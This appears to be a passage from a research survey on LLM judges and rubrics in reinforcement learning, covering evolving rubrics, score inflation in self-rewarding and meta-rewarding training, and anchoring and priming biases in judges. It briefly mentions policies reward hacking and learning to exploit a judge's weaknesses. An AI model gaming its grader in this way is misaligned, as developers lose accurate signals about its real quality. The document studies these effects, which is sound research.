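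Invalid criteria harmed some measures but not others. Without the check, the policy scored 43.1 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 38.9 for a policy trained with fixed rubrics. On LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, it scored 47.8, down from 49.3 before training. A team that looked only at HealthBench would have concluded that the unchecked criteria worked well.

### Replacing only the criteria that every answer meets

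RARE, the method that Tian and colleagues propose, changes a criterion only when all eight current answers get full marks on it. The criterion then adds the same amount to every answer's total, so the current update loses nothing if it is removed. If all eight answers get low marks, RARE keeps the criterion because the policy may still learn to meet it.

GPT-5.4 replaces up to three of these criteria at a time with new ones aimed at differences it finds between the answers. The judge then rescores the same answers, and the new scores count towards the current update. In one case, eight scripts about a ghost all got full marks for including the elements the user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the events made causal sense. A script whose ending explained the earlier clues kept full marks, while one that called the ghost a fear of failure, without explaining the supernatural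 events, got zero.

Tian and colleagues found that criteria penalising a flaw worked better than criteria rewarding a desired quality. Of 3,336 revisions with flaw-based criteria, 78% restored some variation in the scores on the replaced criteria, compared with 68% of revisions with quality-based criteria. The flaw-based criteria also lasted longer. When the same requests came up in the second pass through the data, 24.5% of the flaw-based criteria that had initially lowered some scores had saturated, compared with 34% of the others.

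The policy could stop meeting a requirement once RARE stops scoring it. To check, Tian and colleagues generated new scripts at the end of training and scored them on the criteria that RARE had replaced. About 90% of the scripts still got full marks. The other 10% may have fallen short by chance, because RARE replaces criteria when all eight scripts happen to meet them, and some later scripts would miss them even if the policy had not changed.

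To isolate the effect of a revision, Tian and colleagues used another version of RARE, in which all requests for one type of video share a rubric that GPT-5.4 revises periodically. At the first revision for each of three video types, they made two copies of the policy and trained one with the old rubric and the other with the new one for 20 steps. Both copies had the same data order, optimiser state and random state. Every five steps, GPT-5.4 scored both copies' scripts on twelve fixed metrics. The average lead of the copies trained with the revised rubric grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20, on a 100-point scale.

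Since each pair started from the same checkpoint, earlier differences in training cannot explain the lead. But there were only three pairs, and Tian and colleagues don't estimate how much two copies with the same rubric would differ by chance. One revision also had only a small effect. Over full training runs, periodically revising the shared rubrics gained 1.08 points over keeping them fixed, while flaw-based replacement in separate rubrics for each request gained 3.82.

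The full training runs in the three studies show that changing the criteria does not always help. The benchmarks differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Fixed rubrics | Simpler method of changing rubrics | Method the study proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 70.1 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Tian and colleagues | 72.0 | 70.4 | 75.8 |
| Guan and colleagues | 52.9 | 53.2 | 56.3 |

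The simpler methods were the fixed schedule in the first study, the adaptation of DR Tulu in the second and a separate, untrained criteria writer in the third. They changed the score by between −1.6 and 1.2 points, while the proposed methods raised it by 2.9 to 3.8. Each team had an interest in its own method doing well and ran or selected the comparison methods itself. The adaptation of DR Tulu left out the original's search tools, so its poor result is weak evidence about DR Tulu as a whole.

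The quality of the model that writes the criteria also matters. When Guan and colleagues replaced the untrained 8-billion-parameter writer with GPT-4.1, following DR Tulu's design, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 39.5 to 42.3. But its LLMEval-Med score was still no better than with fixed rubrics.

### Better answers or a different standard?

A changing rubric makes the training score hard to interpret. Suppose a rubric has four criteria worth two points each, and an answer gets 2, 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 7 out of 8. The developers replace the first criterion with a harder one, on which the same answer gets 0, so its total falls to 5. The policy then improves, and a later answer gets 1 on the new criterion and 2 on each of the others. The logged score is 7 again, although the later answer might have earned all 8 points under the original rubric. If the new criterion happened to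 favor what the policy already did, the score could instead rise without any improvement in the answers.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, defines them as criteria designed for "independent and reproducible evaluation". It also describes a move towards rubrics that models keep revising as their abilities grow. Some of these revisions are clearly useful, such as the rules DR Tulu adds against new forms of reward hacking as they appear. But average scores from before and after such a rule is added are not comparable, and a developer can reproduce the old score only by keeping the old rubric.

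One remedy is to keep part of the rubric fixed. EvoRubric scores each answer on both a fixed base rubric and a set of evolving criteria. When Guan and colleagues plotted only the base-rubric scores, EvoRubric's policy ended above the policy trained only on fixed rubrics. A change of criteria cannot explain that lead, because both curves use the same base rubric. However, GPT-OSS-120B provided the scores for both the training and the curves, so both policies could have learned to exploit its weaknesses.

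The benchmark results reduce this concern because a judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them. Human raters also compared answers to 50 medical prompts without knowing which policy had written them. EvoRubric's policy won 42% of the comparisons and lost 28% against a policy trained on criteria from the untrained writer. It led most clearly on conciseness and relevance, and the two policies were close on factual correctness.

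RARE measures gains with twelve metrics that are kept out of training and stay the same when the rubrics change, so the gains don't simply reflect changes in the scoring scale. But GPT-5.4 both revised the rubrics and scored the metrics, and the branch experiment had no other judge. If GPT-5.4 is biased toward a certain kind of script, its revisions could train the policy to write that kind of script, and its scores could then reward it.

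Tian and colleagues checked the main comparison with a second AI judge and with human raters. Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the scripts from flaw-based RARE to those from fixed rubrics for all three video types. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts, with three ratings per pair. The majority preferred RARE in 38 pairs and fixed rubrics in 13, with 9 undecided. Counting undecided pairs as half a win gives RARE a win rate of 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 81%. GPT-5.4's preferences therefore can't explain the whole gain, although the raters were not professional scriptwriters.

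RACE's benchmarks provide a stricter test because they cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, where an answer key or a program can check the result independently of the rubric. They provide less evidence about open-ended writing and advice, where developers most need rubrics.

A fixed measure can also saturate. On RARE's metric for whether a script includes everything the user requested, the untrained policy scored 86.5 out of 100 for 2D animation, the policy trained on fixed rubrics scored 97.5, and the policy trained with flaw-based RARE scored 100. That metric can't measure any further progress, while the score for causal and temporal logic was still 58. A single average over all twelve metrics would hide this difference. If developers replace the saturated metric with a harder one, they will need to rescore the old policies' scripts on it, or the evaluation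 scores will also stop being comparable.

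## Do scores inflate when the judge is trained along with the policy?

When one model is both policy and judge, every update to the policy also updates the judge. This can change the judge's standard by accident, whereas developers who rewrite a rubric change it on purpose. In an early experiment that measured this directly, scores for an unchanged model's answers rose by more than half a point on a five-point scale. Scores don't always inflate, and whether they do seems to depend on what the judge learns from. Later experiments also found other changes in co-trained judges that an average score would not show.

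### How a model trains on its own grades

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* introduced the method in January 2024, using Llama 2 70B. The model first learned to answer from 3,200 human-written examples and to grade from 1,630 sample judgments. It then wrote four answers to each new request and graded each one three times on a 5-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a training pair, unless the two scores were equal. DPO then increased the model's likelihood of writing the higher-scoring answer relative to the lower-scoring one. The updated model wrote and graded the next batch of answers.

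Only the first stage included examples of grading. The later training pairs contained only answers, so any further change in how the model graded was a side effect of learning to answer.

When a model grades its own answers, the training doesn't reward it for giving high scores. As with GRPO, adding half a point to every answer's score leaves the update unchanged unless scores reach the top of the scale and tie.

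A judge's bias towards a particular kind of answer can reinforce itself more easily when the judge is trained along with the policy. Suppose the judge slightly overrates long answers. Long answers will win more often, so the next version of the model will write longer ones. A fixed judge would have the same effect at first, but its bias would stay the same size. A co-trained judge's bias may grow, because the judge shares its weights with a model that has just learned to favour long answers, and no part of the system stays fixed to correct the bias.

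In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training, and its answers lengthened in this way, by 85% on average. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 16% to 28%. Adjusted for length, however, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell to 24.0%. These figures don't show whether the judge's bias grew or merely persisted.

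### Training the judge on its own judgments

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (July 2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, suspected that self-rewarding training stalls because nothing in it teaches the model to judge better. They had the model that writes and judges answers also act as a meta-judge, which compares two judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. This early, small experiment ran for four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters.

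In each round, the model answered 5,000 requests seven times each. It judged every answer 11 times, each time writing a short explanation and a score out of 5. Much as before, the average scores determined which pairs of answers were used for training, but Wu and colleagues favoured shorter answers when scores were close.

To train the model's judging, Wu and colleagues selected, for each request, the answer whose 11 scores varied most. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players, and paired the highest-rated judgment with the lowest-rated one. They then used DPO to train the model to write judgments more like the first and less like the second.

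This created a way for scores to inflate that ordinary self-rewarding training lacks. If one judgment gives an answer a 5, another gives it a 4, and the meta-judge prefers the first, the model learns to give that kind of answer a 5. The meta-judge preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 63.04% of the time in the first round and 97.68% in the second.

The training data didn't teach the model to compare judgments. The meta-judge's bias towards high scores probably grew because it used the same weights as the judge, which had learned in the first round to write judgments with high scores. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgment it saw first, picking it 68% of the time in the second round, up from 44%.

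To measure how the judge's scores had changed, Wu and colleagues had the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct write seven answers to each of a set of test requests, and had the judge score each answer 11 times. The mean score was 4.1 before the judge was trained and above 4.7 after two rounds of training. The model that wrote the answers had not changed, so the rise of more than 0.6 points cannot reflect better answers. In the earlier table of policies and judges, this rise is the difference between the old and new judges' scores for the old policy's answers.

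Rescoring old answers doesn't show which version of the judge was more accurate. If the first version was too harsh, part of the rise could be a correction. But correction seems unlikely to explain most of the rise, because a meta-judge that picks the higher score 98% of the time is giving little weight to the reasons for the scores.

The inflation also left little room on the scale to show improvement. An average answer from the original model scored 0.9 points below the maximum at first and less than 0.3 below it after two rounds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the higher scores sped up saturation and made the judge worse at distinguishing answers. The judge recovered some resolution when it began giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole numbers.

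### Better answers from an inflated judge

The policy still improved while its judge's scores inflated. The table shows the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as scored by an outside GPT-4 judge. It also shows how often the model, as judge, agreed with GPT-4 on pairs of the original model's answers, excluding ties, and with people's rankings of human-written answers.

| Stage | Win rate | Agreement with GPT-4 | Agreement with people |
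|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9% | 56.5% | 62.8% |
| After initial fine-tuning | 25.5% | 51.8% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 27.9% | 57.2% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 32.7% | 56.6% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 35.5% | 61.2% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 39.4% | 59.5% | 63.0% |

Inflation and improvement can coexist because a judge that gives nearly everything between 4.5 and 5 can still put the better answer first.

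It is less clear that the judging improved. Agreement with GPT-4 rose overall, but the test had only 170 pairs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. On a second test, where the judge picked the best and worst of its own answers and GPT-4 checked the choice, agreement reached 79.3% in round 4. A comparison model trained only on answers reached 78.4%, so the meta-judge seems to have added little on this test.

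The judge's agreement with people peaked in round 2, then returned to about where it had started. Wu and colleagues blame the growing difference between the model's own answers and the human-written ones in the test. But they also stopped training the judging after round 2, using only pairs of answers in rounds 3 and 4, because the meta-judge's bias toward the first judgment was limiting further progress. The judge may instead have lost some of what it had learned.

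Nearly half of the gain in win rate since the initial fine-tuning came in those last two rounds. The comparison model, which never trained on judgments, finished at 35.5%, about 4 points behind. Training on judgments may therefore have helped the policy overall, even though it inflated the scores. But the GPT-4 judge had its own biases, and the study included no human comparison of the final answers.

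### Judges that change without inflating

Scores out of 5 work poorly for long mathematical solutions. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for a single step. They therefore built a self-rewarding method around single steps. The model proposes six versions of the next step, compares them in pairs, continues from the winner and trains on the best and worst versions.

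The judge was tested after each round on the same 500 pairs of steps. It learned from labelled comparisons only during the initial fine-tuning.

| Stage | 7-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.2% | 73.4% |
| After initial fine-tuning | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Round 1 | 91.6% | 95.8% |
| Round 2 | 92.0% | 95.2% |
| Round 3 | 92.2% | 95.6% |

Zhang and colleagues describe a pattern of rise, fall and recovery, and suggest that judging recovers as the model gets better at mathematics. The evidence for this is thin. After the large initial rise, the smaller model's accuracy fell by six pairs out of 500 and then rose by three. The larger model's accuracy never moved by more than three pairs between rounds. Chance could easily produce changes this small.

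Three rounds of training on answers did not visibly harm the judging. Over the same rounds, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for the smaller model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the larger one. The fixed pairs do not show how well the judge compared the newer model's own steps, and their labels came from other AI models, not people.

A more recent experiment found that a judge can decide fewer comparisons than before while remaining just as accurate on those it does decide. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas drawn from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If it preferred a different argument when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie.

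De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the judge before and after training on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. On the pairs both versions could decide, the judge chose the argument people preferred 82.4% of the time before training and 82.2% after. But the share of all pairs it left undecided rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. In most of the undecided pairs, the judge's choice changed with the order of the arguments.

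This change is judge drift but not score inflation, because a pairwise judge gives no scores to average. Accuracy on the decided pairs would not have shown the change, since it leaves out ties. Each additional tie weakens the training signal.

The same model became steadier when it answered moral questions itself. On ambiguous scenarios, reversing the order of the options changed its answer in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. Its judging became less steady even though both roles used the same weights, so improvement in one role doesn't guarantee improvement in the other.

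### When the best and worst answers become alike

Self-rewarding training can also stall because the answers become too similar. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds with ordinary self-rewarding and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between the two sets of scores shrank ninefold. The same outside model scored every round, so a change in the training judge's scale cannot explain the shrinkage.

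Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the rejected answers improve along with the chosen ones. They show why this would stall DPO using its gradient, which gives the direction and size of each update:

gradient = −β (1 − σ(r̂)) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and each ∇ term is the change in the weights that would make that answer more likely. The constant β scales the update. The factor 1 − σ(r̂) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the model comes to favour the chosen answer more strongly than it did before the round. If the two answers are nearly the same, their ∇ terms are nearly equal and mostly cancel, so the model learns almost nothing.

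The model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar, which supports this account. But the training judge picked the pairs, so the gap would also have shrunk if the judge had become worse at finding the best and worst answers, even if the answers varied as much as before.

The remedy uses answers from earlier and later versions of the model. The current judge scores answers from both the initial and the current model, and the lowest-scoring one, often from the initial model, becomes the rejected answer. Wang and colleagues then train a temporary model on the resulting pairs to stand in for the next version of the policy. If the temporary model's best answer scores higher than the current model's best, it becomes the chosen answer. They then train the current model again on the improved pairs.

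After two rounds of this method, the model won 29.44% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model. The figure was 19.69% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training, which used a similar amount of compute. The old answers seem to matter most, since a version that used them without the temporary model reached 29.06%, though it needed four rounds. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the method's advantage was less than one percentage point (33.66% against 32.91%).

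The method restores contrast between the answers but doesn't fix the judge's standard, because the latest version of the model still does the scoring. When Wang and colleagues used a separate 13-billion-parameter judge instead, both the ordinary method and their own produced better policies.

### Checking a model's judgments against its own preferences

DPO gives a model a second, less obvious way of ranking answers. Apart from a term that is the same for every answer to a request, the reward it implies for an answer y to a request x is

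r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π_ref is the probability under a reference model, usually an earlier version. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made the model much more likely to write it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues compared this ranking with the one the model gives when a prompt asks it to judge. In ordinary self-rewarding training with Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on 48–52% of pairs in every round. Two coin tosses would disagree just as often.

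At least one of the two rankings must have been poor. On RewardBench, a public test for judges, the prompted judge was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement between the two rankings and used a pair for DPO only when the rankings agreed. They also averaged the judge's verdicts over two prompts and both orders of the answers. With this method, Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.1% to 35.0% over three rounds, compared with a final 24.0% under ordinary self-rewarding training. The plain Mistral-7B model rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while a version trained with a separate reward model reached 15.9%.

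The method corrects for length, which the ordinary version did not, but this accounts for little of the difference. In the last round for Mistral-7B, leaving out the correction lowered the result by only 1.5 points.

Agreement is useful here because random errors in the two rankings are unlikely to coincide. On RewardBench, the rankings were more accurate when they agreed. But the same weights produce both rankings, so they can also agree on a mistake, and penalizing disagreement could train the model to repeat one ranking's errors in the other. More consistent answers aren't always more accurate. In a study by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, a model's accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4% as its answers became steadier.

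### Accepting one's own mistakes

*Verification Mirage* tested whether models find it harder to catch their own errors than those of other models. Six models that read images answered medical questions from five datasets, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The statistical analysis adjusted for how readily each judge accepts answers in general and how convincing each model's errors are to all judges.

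All six models accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At these ratios, a model that accepts 50% of comparable errors from others would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

The most likely reason is that the judge shares the policy's gaps in knowledge, not that it favours the policy's answers. A model that misreads a scan when answering will probably misread it again when judging. When the researchers hid the first answer and had the model solve the problem again, it made the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases.

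They also gave the verdicts back to the models as advice for revising their answers. After five turns, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but approved by the judge. At most 6% had become correct.

The models stayed fixed, so these results concern self-judging, not training. They also come from medical images, where the same researchers found that judges accept wrong answers more often than with general images. Still, an ordinary self-rewarding model has the same weakness from the first round. Further training could make it worse, as it did in Chenyu Zhou's experiment with models trained on their own verdicts.

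### A co-trained judge that improved

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that co-training need not damage a judge. In its system, a challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge scores the answers. A higher score increases the solver's reward and reduces the challenger's. The challenger and solver start from the same Qwen3 model, while the judge is a separate reward model that outputs only a number.

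After each round, Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs of answers, without using the judge's own scores to decide which answer is better. In half of the pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's because only the solver has practised answering. In the other half, the challenger splits the task into smaller ones, the solver answers each, and the challenger combines the results. This combined answer counts as better than the one the solver gives in a single attempt.

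These labels are not always right. Chu and colleagues had an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers. It preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's in 88% of pairs in the first round and about 66% in later rounds. It preferred the combined answer in only 21% of pairs in the first round, but in more than half from the fourth round and roughly 70–80% later. Overall, only about 55% of the first-round labels matched the outside model's choice.

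The judge's accuracy still rose over ten rounds, from 92.61% to 93.95% on RM-Bench, a fixed test in which a judge has to score the better of two answers higher. Almost all the improvement came on the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, so style seems to affect the judge's scores less than it did before.

Co-training the judge also helped the policy, which kept improving for all ten rounds. With a frozen judge, the policy improved just as fast for three rounds but then levelled off, finishing 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. The advantage of co-training was narrower with a smaller judge.

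Two features of the training probably protected the judge. Its mistakes do not become its own training labels, whereas the meta-judge's preference for high scores did. Its weights are also separate from the solver's, so training the solver to answer does not change how the judge grades. Chu and colleagues did not test these features separately. One feedback loop remains, because the solver learns to give answers the judge rates highly, and the judge is then trained to prefer the solver's answers to the challenger's. If the solver has picked up a bad habit that the judge favors, training on these pairs could strengthen that preference. The results on RM-Bench's hard pairs suggest that this did not happen with elaborate style.

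RM-Bench cannot show whether the judge's scale stayed fixed, because it records only which answer scored higher. The judge's training does not fix the scale either. Its loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(J(better) − J(worse))

where J is the judge's raw score and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the difference, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The judge could drift upwards by any amount without a penalty.

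Such drift would matter in J-Zero because the rewards are the raw scores squeezed by σ into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the judge gives the better of two answers a raw score of 2 and the other a 1, which become rewards of 0.88 and 0.73. If both raw scores rise by 3, the rewards become 0.99 and 0.98. RM-Bench would count the judge as correct both times. The solver could still learn from the smaller gap, because GRPO magnifies small differences. The challenger would have more trouble learning, because its reward is based on 1 minus the solver's average reward and would be close to zero for nearly every task. The solver's steady progress over ten rounds suggests that nothing this extreme happened, but it does not rule out a smaller shift.

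## Do earlier answers and scores change a judge's next score?

Co-training changes a judge's weights. Unlike a human grader, a judge with fixed weights has no memory between separate calls, so earlier answers and scores can affect its next score only if they are in its prompt. Some systems include them by grading several answers in one prompt to save money, attaching the score from the previous round, or keeping a whole revision history in one conversation.

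### How much scores vary by chance

A change in a judge's scores is evidence that earlier answers affected it only if the change is larger than the judge's ordinary noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured that noise by showing two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. About 90% of these flips came from 15 of the 29 pairs. At temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words, the two judges' rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

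These rates are probably higher than usual, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. The order of the two answers also varied at random, so some flips may be due to the order rather than chance.

A judge's scores for the same answer also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale, so a single score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that answer.

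Averaging scores makes smaller shifts detectable. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the difference between two averages of 100 scores has a margin of error of about 0.17. Those averages would clearly show a shift of 0.3 points, which would be undetectable in a single score.

### Grading several answers in one prompt

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested whether judges score a text differently after good texts than after bad ones. The judges rated how relevant passages were to a search query, from 0 to 3. Each prompt contained a batch that began with four or eight passages that human assessors had rated all 3 or all 0, and ended with four or eight that they had rated 2. The final passages were the same in both versions. The researchers ran 20 trials for each of ten queries.

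The table shows the published scores for the final passages, averaged over the ten queries. The first three columns of numbers are for batches of four passages followed by four, and the last column is for batches of eight followed by eight.

| Judge | After irrelevant passages | After highly relevant passages | Difference | Difference in longer batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.86 | 1.37 | −0.49 | −0.56 |
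| GPT-4 | 1.67 | 1.08 | −0.59 | −0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.07 | 1.68 | −0.39 | −0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.04 | 1.65 | −0.39 | +0.05 |

In the short batches, all four judges gave the same passages lower scores when they followed highly relevant ones. Chen and colleagues call this threshold priming, because the earlier items seem to set the standard for the later ones. For GPT-4, the difference was about a fifth of the scale.

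The effect shrank for the smaller Llama model in longer batches and slightly reversed for the larger one. It also depended on the query. For a question about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, no judge gave significantly lower scores after highly relevant passages in the short batches, and GPT-4 gave slightly higher ones.

The judges never scored the final passages alone, so the experiment can't show whether strong earlier passages lowered the scores or weak ones raised them. The judges also wrote their scores in order, so they could see their earlier scores when they scored the final passages, and those scores could have contributed to the effect.

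A follow-up by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), covering 49 queries, tried to narrow the difference between the two kinds of batch by telling three judges to imitate people with different personalities, such as someone very open to experience. No personality did so reliably for every judge. High agreeableness narrowed the difference in all eight batch designs for both Llama 3 models but in none for GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism narrowed it in six of eight for each judge, but an instruction with no real effect would do so in about four of eight by chance. The researchers did not test whether any of the instructions made the scores more accurate.

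Some systems send items one at a time but keep them all in the same conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready to use, after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The history changed the probability of a "no" by about 5 percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large on items where the model's verdict already varied from run to run. Having 50 earlier questions and answers had about the same effect as having 5. The direction is unclear, because the paper describes a shift towards "no" while its formula and probability measurements imply a shift towards "yes".

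### Past cases and past decisions

Earlier answers and verdicts usually appear together in a prompt. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested them separately. The models had to approve or deny refunds and other claims under written rules, with three past cases in the prompt. The researchers changed either the facts of those cases or the recorded decisions, and kept the new request the same.

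The experiment used 65 borderline requests, each of which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved on some of four tries and denied on the others. In one, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its cooperative mode. The customer had played for three hours, and the rules guaranteed a refund only for less than two hours of play. The past cases were near-copies of the request with a few details changed. In those that supported approval, for example, the customer had played for at most an hour and a half.

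The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new requests. Without any past cases, it approved 55.1%.

| Decisions recorded for the past cases | Facts supported approval | Facts supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The model tended to follow the recorded decisions. Changing them from "deny" to "approve" raised its approval rate by 42 points, averaged over the two columns. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the prompt showed no decisions, the approval rate was 26 points lower if the past cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same two effects, at 33 and 21 points. Claude Haiku 5.5 was tested only on the effect of recorded decisions, with fictional policies, and its approval rate shifted by 31 points.

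The effect of the facts resembles threshold priming. Three hours of play may look like a lot when three other customers played for less than two. Human annotators judged 40 of the requests, and the effect was about as large on those they would approve (25 points) as on those they would deny (23 points). At least some of the effect therefore moved the model away from the human answer, though the comparison could be sensible reasoning where it revealed a real weakness in the request.

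The recorded decisions mattered less when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. In a separate run, their effect fell from 43 points to 9, while the effect of the facts fell only from 29 to 22. A judge that looks up previously graded answers could therefore be most sensitive to old scores when it finds an earlier version of the same answer. A model that answers the same requests repeatedly during training would produce many such versions.

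The effect of wrong stored decisions is hard to remove. Yao and colleagues had a model decide each retrieved case again before showing it to the judge. When a quarter of the stored decisions were wrong, this reduced the resulting shift by an estimated 31–50%. They had aimed for 70%, and the reduction was not statistically significant. An unplanned analysis gave better results, but the checking model also introduced new errors.

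All these results come from yes-or-no decisions on close calls. The researchers found no reliable effect of recorded decisions on clearer cases, but they tested clearer cases only with less similar past examples.

### A low score from an earlier round

Some systems revise an answer until it passes a judge, and attach the previous score to each new version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how the attached score affects the next one. They used 20 fixed texts that GPT-5.2 wrote to be "competent but not exceptional", five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight judges scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

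Each judge scored each text under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In the second, it also described the text as a revision. In the third, it added an attempt number and a previous score drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. The researchers ran every combination of judge, text and condition 100 times at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 runs, 185,271 gave a valid score.

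The table compares the third condition with the first. The intervals show how much the result depends on the choice of texts.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
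| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt included a previous score. The drop ranged from negligible to more than two-thirds of a point and did not depend simply on model size. The changes in pass rate for the last two judges could be due to chance. Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text. Temperature made little difference.

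Where a judge's normal average for a text was between 3 and 4.5, the score still fell by 0.23 on average, so the effect is not entirely due to scores near the top of the scale having more room to fall than to rise.

A judge can reasonably take an earlier grade into account, since a real grade carries information about the answer. The grades in this experiment carried none, but the prompt presented them as real. The experiment shows that the new scores depended on the earlier grades, but it doesn't show that a judge would do worse with informative ones.

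More importantly, every previous score was below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show what a high previous score does. A previous 4.8 should raise the next score if judges move towards whatever number they are given, but might lower it if any mention of an earlier attempt makes them stricter.

Closer tests of GPT-4.1 give some support to each explanation. On one piece of creative writing, its average score was 5.00 normally, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision and 4.36 when the prompt included a previous score. That last prompt also included an attempt number, which may explain part of the drop from 4.80 to 4.36. It made almost no difference whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, however, each extra point in the previous score raised the new score by about 0.27.

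Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on that summary. In one, they told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring. In the other, they warned it to disregard previous scores, attempt numbers and revision history.

| Instruction | No previous score | With previous score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
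| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Neither instruction reduced the drop, and step-by-step analysis made it larger. With the warning, the new score no longer depended on what the previous score was, but showing the judge a previous score still lowered the new one by nearly half a point. A team that only compared different previous scores would have concluded that the warning worked.

The warning did better in a test with real messages from a compliance system, which GPT-4.1 had to sort into three categories. The researchers took 219 messages that an earlier classifier had labelled correctly and attached a wrong label to each. This lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was there. On another 222 messages, which the earlier classifier had got wrong, showing GPT-4.1 the classifier's label cut the share it labelled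 correctly from 21.6% to 11.3%. Because the warning worked on one task and failed on another, a team has to test such an instruction on its own judge and task.

### Scoring successive revisions

In these experiments, the text stayed the same while the prompt changed. In self-refinement, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, often several times in one conversation. Its scores can still diverge from human scores, even though its weights do not change.

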